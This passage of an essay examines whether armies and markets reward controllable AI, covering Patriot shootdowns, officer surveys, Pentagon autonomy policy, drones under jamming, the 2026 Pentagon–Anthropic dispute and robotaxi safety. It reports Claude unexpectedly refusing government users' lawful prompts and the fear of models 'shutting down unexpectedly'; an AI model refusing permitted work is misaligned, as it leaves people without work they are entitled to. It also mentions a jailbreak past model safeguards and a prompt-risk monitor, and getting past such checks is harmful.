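During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, batteries of the Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, shot down a British Tornado in late March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. SpaceNews reported that a Patriot battery also locked on to an American F-16 two days after the Tornado was shot down. The F-16's pilot mistook it for an enemy battery and fired at it.

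The Patriot's software classified the objects that its radar tracked, and the crew supervised. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootdowns at the request of an Army air-defence general. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the software misclassified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The crews did not catch either mistake. A 2004 Washington Post story, kept in the AI Incident Database, reported that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile.

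The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, partly blamed the electronic system aircraft use to identify themselves as friendly, which had already performed badly in many training exercises. Poor data links could leave a battery "very much alone". The Patriot's operating protocol was also largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

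American batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. Those two mistakes still made up 18% of their engagements, because the batteries fired at only 11 targets in the whole campaign. If Iraq had fired 500 missiles, the same two mistakes would have been 0.4% of engagements, and stopping to check each target might have let missiles through.

Hawley found that operational tests had already shown the software sometimes misclassified targets, but upgrades did not fully fix this and the Army did not teach crews about it. The Army drilled crews in routines more than in judgement, and it posted inexperienced people to key positions in the battery's control station and the battalion's coordination centre. Hawley puts much of the blame on earlier decisions. Over 25 years, engineers had gradually added automation until crews were supervising the system rather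 than operating it, but their training had not changed to match.

After a Patriot battery shot down an F/A-18, American commanders barred crews from putting their launchers in fully automatic mode, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*. Hawley's team later recommended that soldiers, not the software, make the final decision to fire. The Defense Science Board also wanted more operator control, even though it expected combined missile and aircraft attacks to put crews under more strain in future wars.

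So even when crews had only seconds to decide, the people responsible asked for more control once they had seen the weapon in combat. It helped that Iraq fired so few missiles, because crews had time to check a target twice. As with the nuclear locks, the demand for restraint came from higher up the chain of command. A battery crew that holds its fire risks its own life, but its commanders were also responsible for the aircraft.

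Adding a person would not have been enough, because people were already watching and had little information beyond what the software showed them. A person can also overrule a machine that is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that in 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

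### What officers say they trust

The Patriot restrictions came after three deaths. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, an Army lieutenant colonel who teaches at the US Army War College, ran a survey experiment with students there and at the Naval War College to find out whether officers want control before anything goes wrong. The services draw their future generals and admirals from these students. Nearly 100 gave usable responses, and each judged nine scenarios, for a total of more than 800 observations.

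Every scenario described a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against an equally strong enemy. The survey software set nine attributes at random, and officers rated their trust from 1 to 5. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and reports the average for each version of an attribute.

| Attribute | Versions | Average trust |
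|---|---|---|
| Platform | Ground, air or space | No clear effect |
| Purpose | Strikes, or uses such as intelligence collection and protection | Intelligence 0.68, protection 0.66, strikes lower |
| Precision | Moderate, substantial or maximum | 0.59, 0.62 and 0.70 |
| Autonomy | Manual, shared with a person, or full | Shared 0.68, full 0.59, manual also below shared |
| Civilian deaths | From 0–2 upwards | 0.47 at the highest level |
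| Soldiers saved | From 0–2 upwards | 0.58 at the lowest level |
| Contribution to the mission | Low, medium or high | High 0.67 |
| Regulation | None, American or international | American 0.66, international 0.67, none lower |
| Other countries using it | China, Russia, Turkey, France, Israel or Saudi Arabia | No significant effect |

Autonomy affected trust most in strikes, where full autonomy cut it by 0.12. One officer wanted accuracy above 95% from "strike systems without a human to hold accountable". But the officers trusted manual systems less than those with shared control, so they did not want as much human control as possible.

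The differences are also modest. On the original scale, 0.68 is about 3.7 and 0.59 is about 3.4, both above the neutral score of 3, so officers trusted full autonomy less but did not reject it. The highest level of civilian deaths cut trust by 0.31, compared with 0.09 for full autonomy, though the size of that gap depends on how extreme Lushenko made the casualty figures.

Weak oversight lowered officers' trust even in scenarios where China or Russia also used the technology, and trust was about the same whichever country the scenario named. The American public seems to react differently. In a Gallup poll reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 48% opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but opinions changed when people were asked to suppose that another country was working on them. The two surveys measured different things, though,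 since an officer may distrust a weapon and still want the army to have it.

Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, found exactly this in a separate experiment at the same two colleges that month. He varied whether the AI made battlefield or strategic decisions, and whether people or machines oversaw it. Machine oversight of strategic decisions cut officers' trust by 18.8% and their support by 18.3% compared with a baseline group. But of the four combinations, officers gave the most support to battlefield AI under machine oversight, and they supported it significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko thinks they expected it to shorten the time between finding a target and firing at it. This result is stronger evidence against the claim that commanders prefer controllable weapons than anything in the larger experiment, because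 an army buys what its officers support.

Younger people may also demand less of AI. In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at American universities, and collected over 4,000 observations. He wrote for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission.

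Lushenko's officers were a convenience sample, and he warns that they do not represent the US military. The scenarios were hypothetical, and random assignment produced some strange ones, such as a communications relay that kills civilians. Nobody was tired or under fire. The officers also stated their trust without having to give up anything, such as range or numbers, to get the more controllable weapon.

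In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 West Point cadets a few seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice labeled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. They did so 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and 4.6% when its testing was described as unfinished. Whether the adviser was labeled an AI or a human made no significant difference.

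A comparison group of 702 young people with some university education changed their answers more often and paid almost no attention to testing. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training explains the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% right during practice compared with 52%, so they had less reason to change their answers. The cadets' attention to testing is a preference for predictability, which they applied to people as well as machines. This preference was easy to exploit, because the cadets responded to a label about testing even though the survey made the advice right or wrong at random.

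Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 officers on Finland's general staff course in 2023 and 2025 for *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*. Many insisted that a person must make the final decision on lethal force. But by autumn 2025 most opposed restricting AI to routine data collection, because they thought such limits would give the adversary the advantage.

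### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy requires roughly the control that these officers describe, but its wording is loose. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09), issued in 2023 to replace a 2012 version, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. A commander can exercise that judgement by deciding to launch a weapon that then finds its own target, so the directive does not require human review of every attack.

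The Department of Defense also requires an interface that shows trained operators the system's status, makes clear which actions are theirs, and gives them procedures for switching functions on and off. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, so people remain responsible whatever the software does. Senior officials must review autonomous weapons, except for some defensive uses.

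The directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense, and the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon would not disclose whether any weapon had gone through the senior review. Some people in the military nevertheless thought the policy was stricter than it was. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an Army colonel who was developing defences against drones and believed that policy forbade him to use autonomy. His applications were allowed and didn't need the senior review. Cautious programmes may therefore reflect mistakes like his rather than a desire for control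 among officers.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In late July Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The deadline fell on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The Pentagon is also preparing to use autonomous weapons more widely. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and guidance followed two months later, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

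CSIS also wants the definition to cover the software that finds targets and passes them to people. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using one such system, Maven, needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. In the 2026 war against Iran, American forces reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped them attack thousands of targets in a short time. The commanders still decided, so the forces gained speed without giving up human review. But the commanders also had far more decisions to make, which is when approval fatigue is most likely.

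### Jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the strongest case against the idea that armies will favor weapons they can control. Much of the fighting there relies on first-person-view drones, small explosive-carrying aircraft that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. The pilot needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam with radio noise. Jammers tend to sit near the things worth attacking, and a drone loses signal as it dives, so the link often fails in the last seconds of an attack. Developers on both sides therefore build drones that can finish an attack on their own. The pilot marks a target in the video, and software tracks it and steers the drone into it even if the link fails.

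AI has raised the accuracy of these drones from 30–50% to around 80%, according to Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College. At those rates, an army needs two or three drones per hit without the software and 1.25 with it. This is a rough estimate, because its origin is uncertain and it does not separate jamming from pilot error, weather and other causes of misses. Reliable public figures on how many attacks jamming defeats are hard to find.

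Even a mediocre autopilot can beat a good pilot who keeps losing the link, so the argument does not depend on the exact figure. Suppose a pilot hits 60% of the time when the link holds and always misses when it fails, while software alone hits 50% of the time. The software does better once jamming breaks the link in more than one attack in six. If the link fails half the time, the pilot's overall hit rate drops to 30%.

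Under jamming, waiting for the operator may make a drone's whole attack fail. A mistake may also do the attacker little harm, because few friendly troops are on the enemy's side of the front. Patriot crews were in the opposite position, with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

Armies can also protect the link. Both sides fly drones that receive the pilot's commands through a thin trailing optical fibre, which radio jamming can't disrupt. The fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag or break, but units accept these drawbacks to keep a pilot in control until impact, mainly because that gets them more hits.

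### Control before launch and control during the attack

Before launch, an army can test a drone, limit the kinds of target it may attack, confine it to an area and a period of time, or decide not to send it. During the attack, a pilot with a working link can confirm the target, switch to another or call the drone off. If the link is jammed, the pilot loses this control and cannot recall the drone, just as nobody can recall a ballistic missile.

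Most of the control set before launch survives jamming. A time limit, for example, requires only a clock. The exception is an area limit, because a drone can stay inside an area only if it can determine its position. Jamming satellite navigation can prevent it from doing so unless it has another way to navigate.

How much human control remains depends on when the link fails. If the pilot marked a target before losing the link, a person has reviewed the strike, but nobody can cancel it if a civilian car pulls up alongside. This drone does not select its own target, so it falls outside the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. If the drone instead searches an area and picks its own target, nobody has reviewed that target, and the limits set before launch are the only control left. Better jamming pushes armies towards the second kind of drone, because a pilot who loses the link earlier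 may never see the target.

Jamming makes testing and limits more valuable. While the link holds, a pilot can correct a drone that behaves unpredictably, but once it fails, the unit has to rely on knowing in advance what the drone will do. A commander who expects jamming therefore has more reason to want predictable drones, at least where a mistake would hurt his own side. Where it would hurt others, the record of older weapons is discouraging. Soldiers can't control landmines after laying them, and many of the victims are civilians who step on them after the war, which does little harm to the army that left them there. Armies have a much stronger reason to map minefields their own troops must cross.

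## The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy and its dispute with Anthropic

Officers' and soldiers' preferences about AI matter less if the department that buys it for them wants something else. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent Pentagon leaders a six-page strategy on what the department would reward in AI suppliers. Seven weeks later, he moved to cut off one supplier, Anthropic, because it would not lift two restrictions on how the military could use its models. Anthropic had advertised its models as controllable for years, so the episode seems at first to count against the idea that commanders reward controllable AI.

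### What the January memorandum rewards

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon has called itself since September 2025, issued the strategy as a memorandum to its senior leaders and commanders. Hegseth describes military AI there as a race in which "speed wins", and tells the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". This makes the speed argument official policy. In terms of the earlier inequality, Hegseth asserts, without giving figures for either side, that delay does more harm than the errors that slower, more careful adoption would prevent.

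Hegseth wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he makes this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. He creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into statute. He lists testing, certification and the security approvals a system needs to run on a military network as barriers to progress. Officials must report monthly on how quickly the main projects deploy. Future funding depends mostly on how much people use a system and what it does for the mission, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

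Thirty days is a short time to learn how a model fails. Suppose a new model makes a serious mistake on one request in 10,000. A test with 1,000 prompts has only about a 10% chance of showing the mistake, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000 prompts. Software can run that many quickly, but people have to write realistic military prompts and decide which answers are wrong. The newest model also isn't necessarily the most predictable, since Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved far less than accuracy.

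Parts of the memorandum do favour control by the buyer. Hegseth wants modular systems, so that the department can replace one company's component with another's. He forbids models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and he orders benchmarks for objectivity, which will also be a primary criterion. He gives officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to every department contract for AI services, and he requires the department to use models free of usage restrictions that may limit lawful military applications.

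Hegseth does not mention human review in the six-page strategy. One project, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and attacking it. Hegseth does not say who would approve the attack. Directive 3000.09 still required appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it is departmental policy, and the new board formally has the power to waive such requirements.

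### How the dispute began

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and had few complaints until the contract talks. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account and sets out the facts that neither side disputed. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

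Military users had Claude Gov, a version with looser terms than the commercial product. Anthropic allowed them to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform that gives the Pentagon's three million staff access to AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged drafts for three months with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they couldn't agree.

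Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat implied that Claude was essential, even though the first implied that it was a danger to national security.

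Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close".

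### Two statutes, two results

Hegseth used two procurement laws that let the government exclude a supplier. Both had rarely been used, and Lawfare, a website on national security law, found only one publicly reported case. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its appeal brief that the designations rest on separate legal authority, and it challenged them in separate courts. Hickey reported in Lawfare that the company filed both cases on 9 March.

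| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Catch-all term after sabotage and malicious functions | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation | 8 April: left the designation in force |
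| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduced the April order, which came from the same three judges who later decided the case. By May, Anthropic could not sign new defence contracts but could keep working for other agencies, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

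The wording of the laws explains part of the split. Under Section 3252, the risk must come from an adversary, and Judge Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition. Section 4713 covers risks from anyone, so the D.C. judges argued over the word "manipulate". According to the excerpts in Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026), Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao took it to mean operating or controlling a thing for any purpose, as a person does when turning a doorknob. On that reading, a company that trains its model to refuse a task can be a supply chain risk even if it means no harm.

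Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The disputed word ends a list that begins with sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, and she thought this context favoured Anthropic's narrower reading, that the word covers only deliberate subversion by deceptive means. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

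The courts also disagreed about why Hegseth acted. Lin found that he was unlawfully punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She reasoned that the company had kept its restrictions for two years and the Pentagon did nothing until the dispute became public. Katsas found that Hegseth acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term. He reasoned that the company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding and the Pentagon did nothing until the company rejected the term (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). The timing can't show which explanation is right, because Amodei rejected the term and criticised the demand in the same statement.

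Other evidence supports both motives. Michael's memorandum justifying the designation listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company had become a greater risk. Hegseth's announcement contained insults but centred on his demand for unrestricted access. The motive affects what the episode shows about demand, because a government that punishes a critic isn't expressing a preference between products.

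On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of a bad motive. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

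### Could Anthropic interfere with a military operation?

In a four-page memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He called Claude a "black box" controlled by a hostile company and said it might have back doors.

Anthropic answered that it had no way to do this, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. Once the Pentagon or its contractor has installed a model, the model does not change, and Anthropic can't access it or shut it down. To change Claude's behaviour, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor can't intervene, and Anthropic sees neither the scores nor the prompts. Lin wrote that by August the government had backed away from the claim about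 back doors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

Anthropic won this point by showing that it had little control over Claude once the Pentagon had it. Its two restrictions were contract terms that it couldn't enforce technically, and it couldn't directly see whether the Pentagon followed them. If Claude began choosing bad targets, Anthropic couldn't stop it.

The government later made an argument that is harder to dismiss, telling Lin that Anthropic could secretly change a model before delivery to reflect the company's moral views. Developers do shape what a model will refuse, and in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit relied on Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude. The majority wrote that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

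One such case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used the standard commercial version of Claude in 2025 and found that it refused some prompts. Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved the problem. But an unexpected refusal that is only annoying in a health agency could be dangerous in battle. Testing before deployment would probably catch frequent refusals but miss one that happens once in 10,000 requests. Hegseth's 30-day criterion makes rare refusals even harder to catch, because it gives his testers less time to look for hidden restrictions.

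Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that during the oral argument in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions are good reasons to be careful with AI in war, but they fit every large language model on the market, so they don't explain why the Pentagon excluded only one supplier.

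Two incidents made the government's distrust more specific. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but an officer could easily take this to mean that he would have to phone the company during an attack. The Joint Chiefs had objected to locks on nuclear weapons because the code might not arrive in time, even though the person holding it was their own president.

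In the other incident, an Anthropic executive, whom Michael didn't name, asked a military software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. Michael thought the executive was questioning whether the use was proper, but he didn't identify any attempt to stop it. Amodei also told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless thought the episode had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

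### What Anthropic said about reliability

Anthropic defended its restriction on autonomous weapons mainly as a judgement about its product. Amodei wrote to Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how much harm a mistake could do, and that the company knew its models' weaknesses from training and testing them. This is like a manufacturer's warning that a truck can't carry a certain load, which a buyer who cares about predictability should want to hear.

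The restriction on surveillance was also partly practical, because Amodei thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended. But he also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and Anthropic told the court that giving up either restriction would contradict its deeply held values. Michael could expect Anthropic to drop a restriction based on reliability as models improved, but he had no reason to expect it to drop one based on values, and he couldn't tell which other uses it might come to object to.

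Katsas closed his opinion by comparing the two sides' fears. Hegseth feared that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" would cause important military operations to fail. Anthropic feared that unconstrained models would hallucinate targets for lethal force. These fears correspond to the two halves of the always/never requirement for nuclear weapons. Katsas called both prospects deeply sobering and held that the choice between them belongs to the president and the secretary.

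The Pentagon and Anthropic also stood to lose different things. If Claude refused an order in battle, American troops might die, while Anthropic would at most lose a customer. If Claude killed the wrong people, Anthropic would be associated with the deaths without getting any military benefit from the weapon. Each side therefore had reason to worry most about the failure that would hurt it more. Neither would bear much of the harm to a foreign civilian or to an American under unjustified surveillance.

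### What rival vendors accepted

Other companies were ready to take the work. OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The terms reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a staff memo that the press later obtained. His assessment was not neutral, since he had just lost the customer to OpenAI. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Elon Musk's xAI quickly struck a deal for the military to use Grok on classified systems, despite officials' concerns about its security and less than a year after the chatbot malfunctioned publicly in July 2025.

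Hegseth ordered that all AI contracts include "any lawful use" language by early July 2026, so a vendor that has signed one since then has presumably accepted it. Its model may still refuse some lawful requests. If OpenAI's safety layer can block a request, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI a kind of technical limit that its lawyers treated as a danger in Anthropic's product. The Pentagon may have objected less to the restrictions themselves than to a supplier having a contractual right to refuse.

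The Pentagon then moved its work to other suppliers. On 10 September, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the department had moved 90% of its classified AI workload off Anthropic. The next day, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration and the first deployments of frontier models tuned for military use. The department had given itself 180 days in early March, so it was running slightly late.

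### Control in the buyer's hands

A commander may see a vendor's restriction as a loss of control. An officer can't direct Claude to do something Anthropic has ruled out, and if the refusal surprises him, the system is also less predictable. For Anthropic, the same restriction makes Claude more controllable, because it keeps the model out of work where the company expects it to fail. Claude was controllable for many corporate buyers, who agreed with Anthropic about what the model shouldn't do, but the Pentagon disagreed.

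So the dispute refutes the stronger version of the counterclaim, that a developer that restrains its models for safety can expect the market to reward it, but not the weaker version, that commanders want AI they can control. The lawyer Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, gave the buyer's view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a vendor that "reserves control" over lawful military uses leaves the military unsure what it can count on.

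The dispute does not show that the Pentagon was rewarding AI it could control, though. Hegseth demanded authority over the models, meaning the right to use them for any lawful purpose and to replace them at will. He was much less interested in predictability, since he treated testing and certification as obstacles and accepted imperfect alignment in exchange for speed. A military that may use a model however it likes can still be unable to predict what the model will do. Anthropic was offering some information about that, and Hegseth treated the offer as an attempt to seize a veto.

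To get this authority, the Pentagon gave up a product that Hegseth had praised three days before announcing the ban, and it spent more than six months replacing it. By Amodei's account, Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, so the department was mostly securing freedom in future cases. It may have had specific plans for autonomous weapons, or Hegseth may simply have objected to a company setting terms.

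The officers in Lushenko's survey trusted AI more when control was shared and when AI was regulated, so they seem to have wanted something different. None of his scenarios had a company making the rules, so an officer could hold these views and still side with Hegseth against Anthropic. But such an officer would want Congress or the department to set its own limits, and the January memorandum moves away from such limits.

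### Who paid for the refusal

Anthropic's losses were much larger than its contract. The company told Lin that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than 100 corporate customers contacted it in alarm. One partner switched to a competing model for work with the Food and Drug Administration that was unrelated to weapons. When the D.C. Circuit ruled, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic estimated the lost business at billions of dollars and was preparing to go public.

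The lost contract reflects one buyer's preference, but most of the damage to Anthropic came from the government using its power against a company that had turned it down. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, and Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to do so. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, made the same point in the D.C. Circuit, and the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, replied that the department had to act quickly. A customer can't normally order thousands of other companies to stop dealing with the supplier as well. Lin blocked that order, along with Trump's government-wide ban.

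The dispute may still affect competition, because other developers can see what happened. Before February 2026, a developer that insisted on a usage restriction risked losing a sale. Now it also risks a designation that frightens its other customers. Anthropic warned in its petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the ruling stands, a developer that shares Anthropic's doubts about autonomous weapons has a good reason to keep quiet about them.

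### What one administration's policy can show

The memorandum records what one defence secretary wanted in January 2026. If commanders share the views of the officers Lushenko studied, they may adopt AI more cautiously than the secretary asked, and his successor can withdraw the memorandum. Nuclear policy changed direction similarly when Kennedy imposed locks on the bombs only a few years after officials had given up civilian custody of them.

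The policy does show that a very large buyer facing capable military rivals can state in writing that it puts speed ahead of alignment and still find leading developers willing to supply it. This disproves any general claim that military buyers insist on careful AI, but it isn't evidence that the faster approach works better in war.

The same administration acted quite differently when other people were using the models. In April 2026, weeks after the designation, White House officials were discussing working with Amodei on Mythos, a new Anthropic model with uses in cyber defence, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. Then in June the White House imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the newsletter *AI #173*, officials blamed a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards, and complained that Amodei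 hadn't taken it seriously enough. Krikorian writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the order covered every foreign national, including some of Anthropic's own staff, and that the company said it could comply in time only by shutting off all its customers.

The administration's actions show that it cares about control. In February it punished Anthropic for restricting what the American military could do with Claude, and in June it cut off Anthropic's models because the restrictions on everyone else were too weak.

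## Self-driving cars: whether the more cautious companies won

A company that runs driverless taxis has much less freedom than a defence secretary to decide how much risk to accept, because it needs a state permit and its cars' cameras usually record the crash if one of them hits somebody. This makes the industry the best commercial case for the counterclaim. Narayanan and Kapoor use it in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute to argue that safety and competitive success go together.

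Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, reportedly has a strong safety culture, expands conservatively and publishes safety data voluntarily. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), expanded more aggressively and had worse results. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and critics have often accused Tesla of using its customers as beta testers. By 2025 Waymo was ahead, Cruise was about to close and Uber had sold its unit. Narayanan and Kapoor leave Tesla's outcome open. They think safety affected the other outcomes, because losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo, and safety was a factor in Uber's failure.

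### Crash rates in San Francisco

Crash counts from before Cruise's fall are better evidence than judgments of a company's safety culture, which people tend to make after they know how the company did. Chen and Shladover (2024) collected such counts for one city, excluding freeways, in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, using reports that the companies had filed with regulators.

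| Driving in San Francisco | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's human drivers, 2020 | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Self-driving cars with a safety driver, several companies | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 |
| Waymo, driverless | 995,000 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless, unpaid rides | 461,000 | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless, paid rides | 266,000 | 17 | 63.9 |

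Waymo would have had about 15 crashes at the Uber drivers' rate. It had 14, which is no evidence that it was safer than a person. Cruise would have had about 11 but had 44. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large between the two robotaxi companies. Uber's drivers may not have reported trivial contacts, but Waymo and Cruise both had to, so the reporting rules don't explain the gap between them. However, the two companies may have driven different streets at different hours, and most of these crashes were minor.

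Cruise publicly claimed that it had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers. Its benchmark was one human crash every 15,414 miles, or about 65 per million, which is four times the rate Chen and Shladover found for Uber. They suspected that the benchmark counted some crashes twice. A passenger choosing between two apps could hardly have checked these figures, so customers probably didn't avoid Cruise because of its crash rate.

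### How Cruise lost its permits

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's employees met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later said that they had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that the employees had meant to play the whole video and let regulators see for themselves what had happened. A poor internet connection probably disrupted the video in some of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise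 mentioned the dragging aloud.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, mainly on the grounds that the cars were an unreasonable risk to the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide within days. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December the company laid off about a quarter of its staff. A year later Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash and agreed to pay $500,000.

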